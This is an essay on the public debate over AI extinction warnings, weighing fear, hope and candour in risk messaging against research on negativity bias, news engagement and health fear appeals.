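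The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that talk of existential risk lowers public concern about present-day harms. It predicts that people who have just read about extinction will care less about bias or fraud, and political scientists at Zurich have since tested this on readers. Brauner and Chan (2023) replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people could talk about both. This is plainly possible for a reader, who may start worrying about AI because of extinction and go on to worry about fraud, but it is harder for a parliamentary committee with little time. Even if readers are not distracted, the editors could be right about institutions, and testing that would require studying agendas and budgets.

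Critics accuse the companies of benefiting from alarm in several ways. *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, a 2023 article in New Lines Magazine, focuses on Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. It argues that their warnings of an AI apocalypse kept them in the news and made them look like prophets, although it allows that they might believe those warnings. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the problem to the field's name, which she considers a marketing term from the start. She argues that scientists who speak earnestly of thinking machines are drawing on their audience's familiarity with science fiction.

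Critics who regard talk of powerful AI as sales talk have a point, but a company can profit from a true claim. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* replies to these critics that people can dislike AI without ignoring it, and that only those who pay attention can do anything about it. An executive's motive is a good reason to check what they say, but it can't replace checking. Motives are also easy to find on all sides. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), the factions in the AI debate mostly promote their own views without acknowledging the alternatives, and lawmakers who miss the subtext may also miss the real consequences.

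The claim by Nature's editors that alarm weakens the case for regulation looks doubtful, judging by what alarmed people ask for. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared manifestos from three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, wanted an international effort to halt or strictly control AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen, the optimist of the three, treated regulation as an enemy. But the manifestos can show only what their writers want, and the editors were worried about what governments would do. Researchers could test that by tracking investment and legislation after the major warnings.

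The editors' worry about competition between nations is more convincing, and Pinker shares a version of it. He argued that false alarms can be catastrophic, as when fear of an imaginary "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. Torres answered that people have also suffered badly from ignoring true alarms, and that the sober warnings of scholars are nothing like the speeches that led to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. But a sober warning can still frighten a government, and public warnings that AI could give its owner enormous power also reach the people who most want that power.

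### Credibility

Another objection is that warnings which don't come true make people less likely to trust later ones. Eric Zencey, whose remark about the seductions of apocalyptic thinking Pinker had borrowed, raised this concern in a message that Torres (2019) published in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*. Zencey explained that he had held back when he wrote about ecological collapse in 1988 because he wanted the environmental movement to reach an audience and didn't want to risk being "apparently disproven in the short run". He also regretted having known so little then about how fast the damage would come. His restraint had protected the movement's reputation, but he later thought his warning had been too mild.

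Writers who give dates run the greatest risk of being proved wrong. Coxon's date is the end of the decade, when anyone can check whether AI has killed people, whereas a forecaster who says only that AI might one day be dangerous can never be proved wrong. This is unfair to people who commit themselves, because a dated forecast gives the public far more information than a vague one.

The problem of false alarms is worse when warnings are about probabilities, because even an accurate warning can look like a false alarm. Suppose a forecaster warns of five unconnected disasters and correctly gives each a 10% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. More often than not, all five warnings will look like false alarms, although the forecaster made no mistake. Warnings of extinction are a special case because nobody would be left to remember one that came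 true.

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Pinker thinks the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000 was a delusion. Torres quotes John Koskinen, who led the American government's preparations, as saying that people who heard the warnings and then saw nothing happen could easily decide it had been a hoax. The record of past warnings offers some evidence on whether disappointed audiences stop listening.

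### A small chance of a very large loss

The philosopher Huw Price wrote the fullest reply to Nature's editors, first with a co-author in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly 2023) and then alone. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) starts from the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 1% of eight billion, or 80 million lives. Suppose that a $1 billion research programme would reduce the chance from 1% to 0.9%. On average it would save eight million lives, at $125 each. If the programme had only one chance in a hundred of working, the cost would rise to $12,500 a life, which is still very cheap.

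More generally, looking into a danger is worthwhile when

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of the danger that the inquiry can be expected to remove, and C is the cost of the inquiry, measured in the same units as L.

The answer can stay the same even if experts disagree widely about p. Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned afterwards put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers' figure applied to AI, the expected loss would fall to 80,000 lives, and the $1 billion programme, assuming it worked, would save 8,000 of them at $125,000 each. Many governments would still consider that good value. Price proposed a much stricter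 standard from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and called even that a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept for the whole species.

Price concluded from this that the two sides don't carry the same burden of proof. A criminal court puts the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and an emergency room admits many patients with harmless chest pain because missing a heart attack is worse. With AI, Price argued, the burden should fall on those who want to set the danger aside. Nature's editors had done this by contrasting "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks", but Price thought the journal couldn't possibly have had the expertise to be certain enough. In Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a blogger who was not a "doomster" sided with the doomsters on this occasion because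 the editors had dismissed the danger without engaging with it.

The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would justify alarm about any imaginable disaster. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet, promises an enormous reward tomorrow, and raises the reward whenever you express doubt. Suppose somebody claims that a certain song will end the world if enough people sing it, and you put the chance at one in a billion. The expected loss is eight lives. If the person adds that a trillion future people would also never be born, the expected loss rises to over a thousand lives, although you have heard no new evidence. Price illustrates the worry with NASA, which could have asked its engineers when they would ever want to launch.

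Price replied that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that nobody with relevant expertise fears the song. Price also argued that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster aren't tiny. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cited, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on how the question was worded, put the probability at 10% or more.

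Pinker would object that such figures only measure how confident somebody feels, because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the disasters. Price replies that the engineers who feared for Challenger had no large trials to go on either, and still had to decide. That is true, but they had designed the part that failed and knew what cold weather did to it, whereas researchers who fear superintelligence are judging a machine that nobody has built. Price concedes that the link between expert and machine is less direct for AI. That indirectness is a reason to give the 10% a wide margin of error, but not to treat it as zero.

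The formula also gives some protection against muggers. Nobody knows what research would make the song safer, so r is close to zero. C also has to include the harm that a false alarm might do. If fear of AI could start an arms race, that danger belongs in the calculation, with a loss as large as the one the alarm was meant to prevent. A quiet research programme is unlikely to start an arms race, but a frightening public campaign might. Price's rule is therefore a strong argument for taking the risk seriously and a much weaker one for frightening people about it. It also doesn't answer the editors' complaint about the companies, since a danger can deserve attention and still be good for business.

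### Candour

Some people who fear AI think that if they believe a technology may kill everyone, they owe it to the public to say so, whatever the effect on the audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI, the institute where both work, writes just as bluntly. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote its statement that artificial superintelligence "will be able to destroy us".

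The case for sounding alarmed is that a calm tone can misinform. Listeners judge a danger partly by how worried the speaker sounds, so someone who privately expects extinction but talks in public about "governance challenges" will mislead them even if every sentence is true. Six months before Challenger exploded, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" and loss of life. A milder memo about how rubber seals perform in cold weather would also have been accurate, but his managers would have learned less from it. Price adds that experts are supposed to say unwelcome things, and that people who lose respect for a messenger because they dislike the message should treat that reaction as a danger sign.

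Boisjoly's frankness didn't save the Challenger crew. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours against launching, but a NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and the managers overruled them. This outcome is harder to accept for people who defend candour because it works than for people who defend it as a duty, since a duty to warn doesn't lapse when the warning fails.

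Candour also doesn't make a belief correct. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, isn't fatalistic, because it implies a remedy, which is not to build the machine. But it allows no chance of survival if somebody does. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would mislead people by repeating the title, and has just as much of a duty to say "10%". If everyone who worries about AI spoke candidly, the public would hear many different forecasts, most of them less quotable than the book's title.

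The duty seems to cover conduct as well as words. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, argued that if the executives who had signed the extinction statement really thought current AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe us out, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. An executive could answer that the danger lies in later systems, or that less careful rivals would carry on. Either answer may be honest, though it would also be convenient for the executive. A candid executive would at least say which systems would be too dangerous to build and what evidence would make the company stop.

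Campaigners face a version of the same problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that messages about jobs and children mobilise more people than messages about extinction do. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction could talk only about jobs without lying, and would probably win more support. But voters who later learned of the campaigner's main fear might feel manipulated, with some reason. Researchers could measure how much trust campaigners lose this way, though no result would settle whether they should be candid. Researchers could also test the claim about tone by giving people the same probability in calm and in urgent language and asking how likely they now think the disaster is.

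### Something to work towards

Advocates of hope argue that people work harder and longer if they can picture what they are working for. Dread, they say, may get someone to sign a petition, but it gives governments that disagree about almost everything very little to work toward together. Both this argument and the charge of fatalism are claims about motivation that experiments could test.

Many of the people who warn about extinction already have such a picture. Torres mentions the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and wrote a "Letter from Utopia", in which a blissful future being explains how to get there. Its most urgent advice is to "secure life!" On this view, extinction would be so terrible because it would prevent a future that could be very good. Pinker rejects this kind of bliss. In his reply to Torres on Why Evolution Is True, he listed the progress he does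 endorse, which includes eradicating particular diseases, reducing war and expanding education. People have already achieved some of this, so readers can more easily see a way to the rest. In the Globe and Mail essay, he pointed out that the world had cut its nuclear arsenals by 85%.

Amodei has written at length about both the benefits and the dangers of AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what powerful AI might do for disease, mental illness, poverty and democracy if all goes well. It argues that fear isn't enough to motivate people and that they need hope too. Amodei also wrote that he had said little about the benefits until then, partly because AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology. *The Adolescence of Technology* covers dangers including loss of control, biological weapons and dictatorship.

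The two essays are best read together, because an AI that could cure most diseases within a decade would also know enough to design new ones. Someone who read only the hopeful essay might conclude that every month of delay means more deaths, while someone who read only the other might conclude that every month of delay makes people safer. Amodei's essay of September 2026 discussed both the benefits and the dangers, and used the hope of cures to argue for care and for rules, since a disaster could also deprive people of the benefits.

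Hope can harm public discussion as easily as alarm can. In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen claims that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". Oldenburg and Papyshev found that he presents optimism as a moral duty and often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists". On this view, any rule that slows technology does harm by definition, which leaves little to discuss with people who want such rules. Amodei is far more careful, but he runs a company that sells AI, so he had good reason to fear sounding like a propagandist. Readers have no sure way to tell a sincere vision from an advertisement when both promise the same cures.

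Optimists needn't oppose rules, however. The Distributed AI Research Institute, the third camp in Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison, concentrates on harm to marginalised people but also wants to "imagine better futures", in which communities can refuse a harmful system even when engineers are able to build it. One manifesto from each camp is too few to show how often optimism becomes an argument against regulation, but Andreessen and the institute show that whether it does depends on what the optimist hopes for.

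### A quarrel with both stories

Some writers think alarmed and hopeful people make the same mistake about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI almost as a separate species. They compared it instead with electricity and the internet, which had large effects but still count as normal technology.

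In November 2026 they restated the position with a third author in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's potential to transform society and whether people take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects. People who see the potential but not the bottlenecks are *technological determinists*, who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of the prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years, which they link to *Machines of Loving Grace*. They would presumably also call the prediction of a sudden robocalypse determinist, since it too requires a superintelligence that nothing can slow down.

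Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who defend existing institutions as they are. The consultant Neely (2026) repeats their example from medicine in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. A determinist overlooks the trials, and a sceptic cites them as proof that little will change. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether doctors and regulators could redesign the trials so that patients benefit sooner. Neely notes the fair objection that organisations that rush to redesign themselves often break controls they later wish they had kept.

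This position has the advantage of giving many people something to do, which alarm and hope often don't. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. A hospital or bank can work on its own resilience before anyone solves the alignment problem.

People who are alarmed about AI reply that the whole approach depends on a comforting forecast. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the 2025 essay became popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to sharing the wish. This argument is no better than the charge that doom sells, since a forecast can be both welcome and true. The disagreement about speed is more serious. If human institutions set the pace, advice to build resilience is sensible and talk of imminent extinction is misleading. But if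 AI systems can soon improve themselves faster than institutions can respond, a hospital that has spent five years preparing may still have prepared for the wrong thing.

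## Whether people notice bad news more than good news

Writers who favour alarm often assume that people respond more to fear than to hope. Part of that claim is about attention, and psychologists have found that people usually notice bad things more than good ones. In news, though, this difference is smaller than the newsroom saying "if it bleeds, it leads" suggests, and it may not extend to frightening news.

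### Why bad things might get more attention

*Negativity bias* is the tendency of bad information to affect attention, memory or judgement more than equally strong good information. Two teams of psychologists reviewed the evidence for it in 2001. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) collected findings on subjects including friendship, money and trauma. In one diary study, people who had a bad day tended to feel worse the next day too, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. Another study found that living close together makes two people more likely to become friends, but raises their chance of becoming enemies even more.

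Baumeister and colleagues explained the bias by evolution. An animal can look for another meal if it misses one, but failing to notice a predator may kill it. Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, the other 2001 review, added that predators move fast and leave no time for trial and error. On this account, an animal is better off running from a hundred harmless rustles in the grass if doing so lets it escape one leopard. Most of its alarms would be false, so a warning's power to grab people's attention is poor evidence that the warning is true.

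Rozin and Royzman were most interested in mixtures of good and bad. A cockroach that touches a meal ruins it, but no delicacy can make a plate of cockroaches appetising. If arguments work the same way, readers of an essay that combines cures with catastrophes, such as Amodei's, may come away thinking mainly about the catastrophes. Rozin and Royzman also mentioned some evidence, mostly from animals, that bad things gain power faster than good things as they get closer, though they called it "minimal but provocative". If this applies to forecasts, a disaster predicted for the end of the decade might gain more force from being near than a cure predicted for the same year.

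The two reviews differ on how general the bias is. Baumeister and colleagues found hardly any exceptions. One of them later told the British Psychological Society, in *'Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things'*, that they had searched hard for exceptions because these would have made the theory more interesting. Rozin and Royzman considered the bias "far from universal". For example, people use positive words more often than negative ones and tend to see the world positively. One explanation is that bad events are rarer than good ones, so it makes sense to expect good events but watch for bad ones. This would also mean that rare good news can stand out, and that warnings lose some of their advantage once they become routine.

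Baumeister's rule holds only if the good and the bad are equally strong, which is hard to arrange outside a laboratory. Researchers can compare losing $50 with winning $50, but nobody knows how many cured diseases would balance one extinction. We therefore can't use the reviews to predict whether Coxon's thread or Amodei's essay would hold more readers.

People sometimes confuse negativity bias with *loss aversion*, which concerns choices between gains and losses. A loss-averse person minds losing $50 more than they enjoy gaining $50, and so turns down bets that would make money on average. If losses count twice as much as gains, a coin toss that risks $50 has to offer at least $100 to be worth taking. Rozin and Royzman treat loss aversion as one form of negativity bias, and note that it doesn't always occur. It could strongly affect how someone decides whether faster cures are worth a risk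 of disaster. But a person scrolling past a headline isn't choosing between a gain and a loss, so experiments with bets don't help much to predict which headlines people will stop at.

### Bodily reactions in 17 countries

Most early studies of negativity bias used small groups of British or American volunteers, often students. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, tested 1,156 people in 17 countries on six continents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why does so much news seem negative?* (2019), the researchers recruited people in marketplaces in Ghana and took their equipment to a shed in a construction compound in India.

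Each participant watched seven BBC World News reports in random order, some negative and others positive, while wearing sensors on their fingers. The sensors recorded heartbeat and *skin conductance*, which rises when a person sweats slightly and is a common measure of arousal. On average, skin conductance and heart rate variability were higher during the negative reports. Soroka and colleagues took the change in heart rate variability as a sign of attention.

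Participants varied a lot around the average. The Los Angeles Times reported that roughly two in five showed either no bias or a bias towards positive news. The effect on skin conductance was statistically significant in nine of the 17 countries, but the samples averaged fewer than 70 people per country and may have been too small to detect it in the other eight. Neither country nor politics explained much of the variation between people. *Negativity Biases and Political Ideology* (2020), by the same team, found no strong support for the link between a strong negativity bias and conservative views that earlier American research had suggested.

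The effect was also weak. Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, reanalysed the original data and found that when a report became more negative by one standard deviation, the measure of skin response rose by 0.042 standard deviations. They then repeated the experiment in the Netherlands with four of the original reports. Two were bad news, about a fire that destroyed a town in Peru and a food shortage in Niger, and two were good news, about zoo gorillas released into the wild and an 11-year-old who makes animated films.

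Among the 97 people in the Dutch analysis, the effect was 0.019, less than half the original, and not statistically significant. Plausible values ranged from −0.019 to 0.056, which includes both zero and the original result, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the effect. Dubèl and colleagues got 0.039 when they pooled their data with the original study's, but almost all of the pooled data came from the original.

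The Dutch team also asked viewers how they felt, and their answers went against negativity bias. On a nine-point scale of arousal, viewers gave the positive reports an average of 6.45 and the negative ones 4.76. These ratings had almost no correlation with their skin conductance. Viewers did say they found the negative reports unpleasant, and sensors above the eyebrow showed that they frowned at them. Whether bad news excites people more than good news therefore depends on whether researchers ask viewers or measure their skin conductance. The study used only two reports of each kind, so the positive ones may also have been unusually exciting.

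### What Upworthy's readers clicked

Online readers can choose what to read, unlike viewers in a laboratory, who have to watch whatever the researchers show them. The website Upworthy left an unusually good record of its readers' choices. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to different visitors at random, and counted the clicks. Since the story stayed the same, any difference in clicks must come from the headline, the picture beside it, or chance.

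Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained 22,743 of these tests from 2013 to 2015. After they removed tests that didn't compare different headlines, 12,448 remained, with about 2.8 million clicks. They scored each headline with a dictionary of positive and negative words. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%, even though Upworthy advertised itself as a source of positive news.

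These percentages are relative to a very low base. The average click rate was 1.39%, or 139 clicks for every 10,000 times the site displayed a headline. One more negative word would raise that to about 142 clicks. About three more clicks in 10,000 won't matter to a campaigner with a small mailing list, but if 100 million people saw the headline, roughly the audience reported for Coxon's posts, the extra word would bring in about 32,000 more readers.

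Other features of a headline mattered more than the number of negative words. One Upworthy test compared four headlines for a story about a little girl and some cartoons. The most successful, with the word "crushed", had a click rate of 1.10%, and the least successful, with the word "troubling", had 0.66%, though each contained exactly one negative word. Across all the tests, longer headlines did better, and later headlines did much worse than early ones. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new to readers. If they are right, a striking way to warn about AI may also stop working once everybody has copied it.

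Not all negative words are frightening, and the difference mattered. Robertson and colleagues also scored headlines for words linked to particular emotions. They had predicted that words of sadness, anger and fear would attract clicks and that words of joy would put readers off. The table shows, for each kind of word, how the odds of a click changed when a headline had one standard deviation more of it.

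| Emotion | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | More clicks | 0.7% higher |
| Anger | More clicks | No clear effect |
| Fear | More clicks | 0.7% lower |
| Joy | Fewer clicks | 0.9% lower |

The study found that negative words in general gave headlines an advantage, but fearful words gave them a small disadvantage, nearly as large as that of joyful words. It therefore poorly supports the claim that frightening headlines about AI will win readers. It doesn't prove that fear repels people either, because it measured fear by matching words against a dictionary. "We have ten years left" might terrify a reader without containing a single fearful word, and a joke about spiders might contain several. The study also used Upworthy stories from 2013 to 2015, which tell us little about how people react to the possibility that machines will kill them.

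Robertson and colleagues suspect that clicking and sharing work differently, because people click in private but share in front of friends and coworkers. Earlier research had linked fear and anger to sharing, so a frightening post about AI might spread widely among people who never open the article. The Upworthy data can't test this because they record only clicks.

### Facebook, retelling and the people who look away

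The best recent challenge is *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025), which covers a much broader set of publishers. The researchers analysed about 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in the United States and five European countries. The posts date from January 2020 to April 2024, a period that included a pandemic and the start of the war in Ukraine. The researchers trained a language model to label each post as negative or not, counting both bad events and a negative tone as negative.

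Only about one post in eight was negative. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than the rest, while shares did not differ significantly. For political news, negative posts got 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments. Talaga and colleagues found that the effect varied a lot in size between outlets and was reversed at some. They argue that studies of a single publisher, such as Upworthy, can therefore be misleading.

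Their study covers far more outlets than Robertson's, but it is weaker evidence about cause. Outlets don't publish positive and negative versions of the same story, so the negative posts were about different events from the positive ones. The data also don't include how many people saw each post. Negative posts may have got fewer reactions because Facebook showed them to fewer people, or because people who read them in full felt uncomfortable reacting to, say, a report of a massacre. Both results could be true if a negative word makes a given story slightly more clickable but readers still prefer to discuss lighter subjects.

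The evidence on sharing is mixed too. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) found the effect its title describes, but it looked at articles that users themselves had posted, whereas Talaga and colleagues counted how often people passed on the outlets' own posts. Users who post a link choose it from everything they have read, and may well choose the alarming one. Despite these disagreements, *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 paper on psychology's gloomy picture of human nature, says that negativity "demonstrably drives engagement". This fits the headline tests but is too confident for news as a whole.

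Bad news may have a clearer advantage after people have read it. *'A fiction author can do anything, we're bound by the facts'* (2025), a paper on storytelling in science, describes an experiment in which stories were passed from one person to the next. People remembered more from stories with bad events than from those with good ones, and they turned ambiguous events into bad ones as they retold them. Something similar may have happened when headlines reported the 2023 extinction statement.

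Dubèl and colleagues warn that the unpleasant feelings negative news produces can lead to fatigue and eventually to *news avoidance*, in which people deliberately stay away from the news. Most research on attention would miss this. Soroka's participants couldn't change the channel, and Upworthy's tests counted only people who were already on the site. A grim headline could win every such test while slowly shrinking the audience. To detect this, researchers would have to follow the same readers for months and leave them free to stop reading.

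Optimism also lets people discount bad news, even when they pay attention to it. *Optimism bias* is the tendency to expect one's own future to be better than the facts justify, often by assuming that misfortune happens to other people. A translator may read every article about AI and unemployment, agree that translators' jobs are at risk, and still expect to keep working. This is harder with extinction, since nobody can expect to be the exception. An optimist would have to doubt that the disaster will happen or trust that somebody will prevent it. Optimism bias is compatible with negativity bias, because a person can notice a danger quickly and still underestimate their own risk.

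### What a click or a raised pulse can't show

Sweat on a finger shows how strongly a person reacts, but not whether they are frightened, delighted or annoyed. It doesn't show belief either, since people sweat at horror films they know are fiction. A click is just as ambiguous. Someone might open an article headed "AI could kill everyone" because they are worried, want to laugh at it or collect examples of bad journalism. Robertson and colleagues make no claim about what readers felt. Upworthy's records contain only totals for each headline, so nobody can check whether the people who clicked finished the article, believed it or did anything afterwards.

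*Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion* (2025) comes closer to measuring behaviour. In two experiments, participants saw either negative or neutral news, then made choices that involved known risks or unknown odds. The first experiment had only 37 people in its negative group, too few to rule out a small effect, so the researchers ran a second with a larger and more representative sample. Negative news put people in a worse mood but didn't make them more cautious. However, choices in an experiment are very different from joining a protest or voting for a law on AI, and the news wasn't about a danger that participants could help prevent.

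## When fear or hope changes what people do: evidence from health and climate

Most research on whether frightening messages change behaviour concerns health. In a typical experiment, one group sees an alarming message about smoking, tetanus or reckless driving, and another sees a milder message or none. Researchers then compare their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. By the early 1990s, some of these messages had worked, while others had failed or even backfired. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte tried to explain the difference in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, which introduced the *extended parallel process model*.

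### Judging the threat, then the remedy

In Witte's model, a person who receives a frightening message makes two judgements in turn. They first judge the threat, based on how likely they think the harm is to reach them and how bad it would be. If the harm seems unlikely or minor, they ignore the message, however good its advice. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gave the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials advised about 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but people tended to assume that their own homes had less radon than average, and few responded.

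People who do feel threatened then judge efficacy, which Witte splits into *response efficacy* (whether the action would work) and *self-efficacy* (whether they can carry it out). If they feel capable, they act to reduce the danger, which Witte calls *danger control*. If they feel helpless, they try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is trying to manipulate them. Witte calls this *fear control*, and it leaves the danger unchanged.

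Suppose a student reads two warnings. One is about HPV, a common virus that can cause cancer, and recommends a vaccine. The other says a company is about to train an AI that could kill everyone and calls for a halt.

| Judgement | HPV | The training run |
|---|---|---|
| Could it happen to me? | Yes, the virus is common | Yes, if the warning is right |
| How bad would it be? | Cancer | Death, for everyone |
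| Would the remedy work? | Yes, the vaccine is effective | Perhaps, if rival companies stopped too |
| Can I carry it out? | Yes, by making an appointment | No, the company decides |
| Predicted reaction | Danger control | Fear control |

The student can book the vaccination the same day, or at least look up more information, which *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* also counts as danger control. But the student has no say over the training run. They could write to a legislator but may doubt that one letter would change anything. The model predicts that they will stop reading about AI, dismiss the danger as hype, or conclude that whoever gave the warning wants publicity.

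Witte also proposed a *critical point*, where the threat begins to outweigh people's sense of efficacy. Before that point, a more frightening message makes people more willing to act, but after it they give up and turn to managing their fear. If this is right, making the danger sound worse will at some point do harm unless campaigners can also offer the public a more convincing remedy.

The model is easier to apply to reactions to a vaccine than to reactions to AI. Witte counted angry protests by the neighbours of a nuclear reactor as fear control, but protest may be the only influence those neighbours have. The same could be true of someone who pickets an AI laboratory. Denial is also hard to identify when experts disagree. Insisting that HPV is harmless is a factual error, but someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone may have weighed the arguments and found them weak.

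### What the health experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a *meta-analysis*, a study that pools the results of many others to estimate an average effect. It covered 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. On average, the more frightening message moved people towards its recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.35.

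To see how big that is, choose one person at random from the group that saw the more frightening message and one from the comparison group. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the chance that the first person scores higher is

P = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where d is the effect size and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For d = 0.29 the chance is about 58%, compared with 50% for a message that does nothing. The table gives the same conversion for other results in the meta-analysis.

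| Fear appeals | Samples | Effect size (d) | Chance of scoring higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | 0.29 | 58% |
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 62% |
| Without an efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 | 56% |
| Recommending a single action | 82 | 0.43 | 62% |
| Recommending repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 56% |
| About the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 | 57% |
| High rather than moderate fear | 21 | −0.05 | 49% |

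Messages that said the remedy works, or that the audience could use it, had about twice the effect of messages that didn't. This agrees with Witte's model. But fear without such a statement still worked a little on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, action or audience for which fear reliably backfired. A strict version of the model, in which fear without efficacy turns people against the advice, therefore looks wrong. The last row is also some evidence against the critical point, since very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, but that comparison uses only 21 samples and its margin of error runs from −0.34 to 0.24.

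The experiments behind these averages vary widely, and some fit the model much better than others. In one by Wong and Cappella, fear had no effect on the intentions of people who heard a weak case for the remedy (−0.01), but a large effect on people who heard a strong one (0.81). Each comparison involved nearly 280 people. In a much smaller experiment on bulimia, frightened participants who heard a weak case for getting help were less likely to seek it than the comparison group. But in an experiment on exercise, fear was most effective with no efficacy statement.

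An experiment on tetanus vaccination may explain some of the exceptions. Fear had nearly the same effect with an efficacy statement (0.52) as without one (0.59). This fits Witte's model, in which people who hear nothing about a remedy fall back on what they already believe, and most people presumably believe that vaccines work. Few members of the public can have a settled opinion on whether a halt to AI training would work, so a campaigner for a halt has to include an efficacy statement.

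Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of efficacy separately across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear changed intentions and behaviour more when the message said the remedy works. Telling people that they could carry it out made no detectable difference, although Witte's model requires both beliefs, possibly because most people already know they can make a doctor's appointment or put on sunscreen. If so, the result may not apply to AI, because people have good reason to doubt that they can do anything about it.

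*Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change* (Ferrara, Roberto and Witte, 2012) describes an earlier meta-analysis that compared Witte's model of fear appeals with a simpler one. In Witte's model, only people who feel both threatened and able to act should change. In the simpler model, threat and efficacy each make change more likely on their own. Both models fitted the data, but the simpler one fitted better. Stronger fear appeals also provoked stronger defensive reactions, especially when the case for the remedy was weak. People may therefore react defensively to a warning that offers little hope and still, on average, move slightly towards what it recommends.

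Changing what people do is harder than changing what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not increase vaccination. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such results. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Kok and colleagues argued in 2018 that fear works only in very rare cases, and their argument drew at least seven published replies.

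Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both of the newer meta-analyses, doesn't recommend relying on fear alone. She told the American Psychological Association in 2015 that training people in the skills they need would probably work better in most contexts (Medical Xpress, *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all*, 2015). Her later analysis with Bigsby found no benefit from adding instructions to a frightening message, but people learn less from reading instructions than from training.

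None of this shows whether fear works better than hope. The health experiments compared a frightening message with a less frightening one, or with none, so a hopeful message might have worked better than either. Only 71 of the 248 samples in the Tannenbaum meta-analysis included a question about how afraid people were, and some of the messages may have worked by making people angry or disgusted.

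### Reminders of death

*Terror management theory* gives a different reason to expect extinction warnings to fail. According to the theory, people who think about their own death defend themselves against the anxiety this causes. At first they push the thought away, for example by disputing the evidence. Later they cling to whatever supports their self-esteem. An engineer who takes pride in building AI might therefore respond to a warning of human extinction by becoming more devoted to the work.

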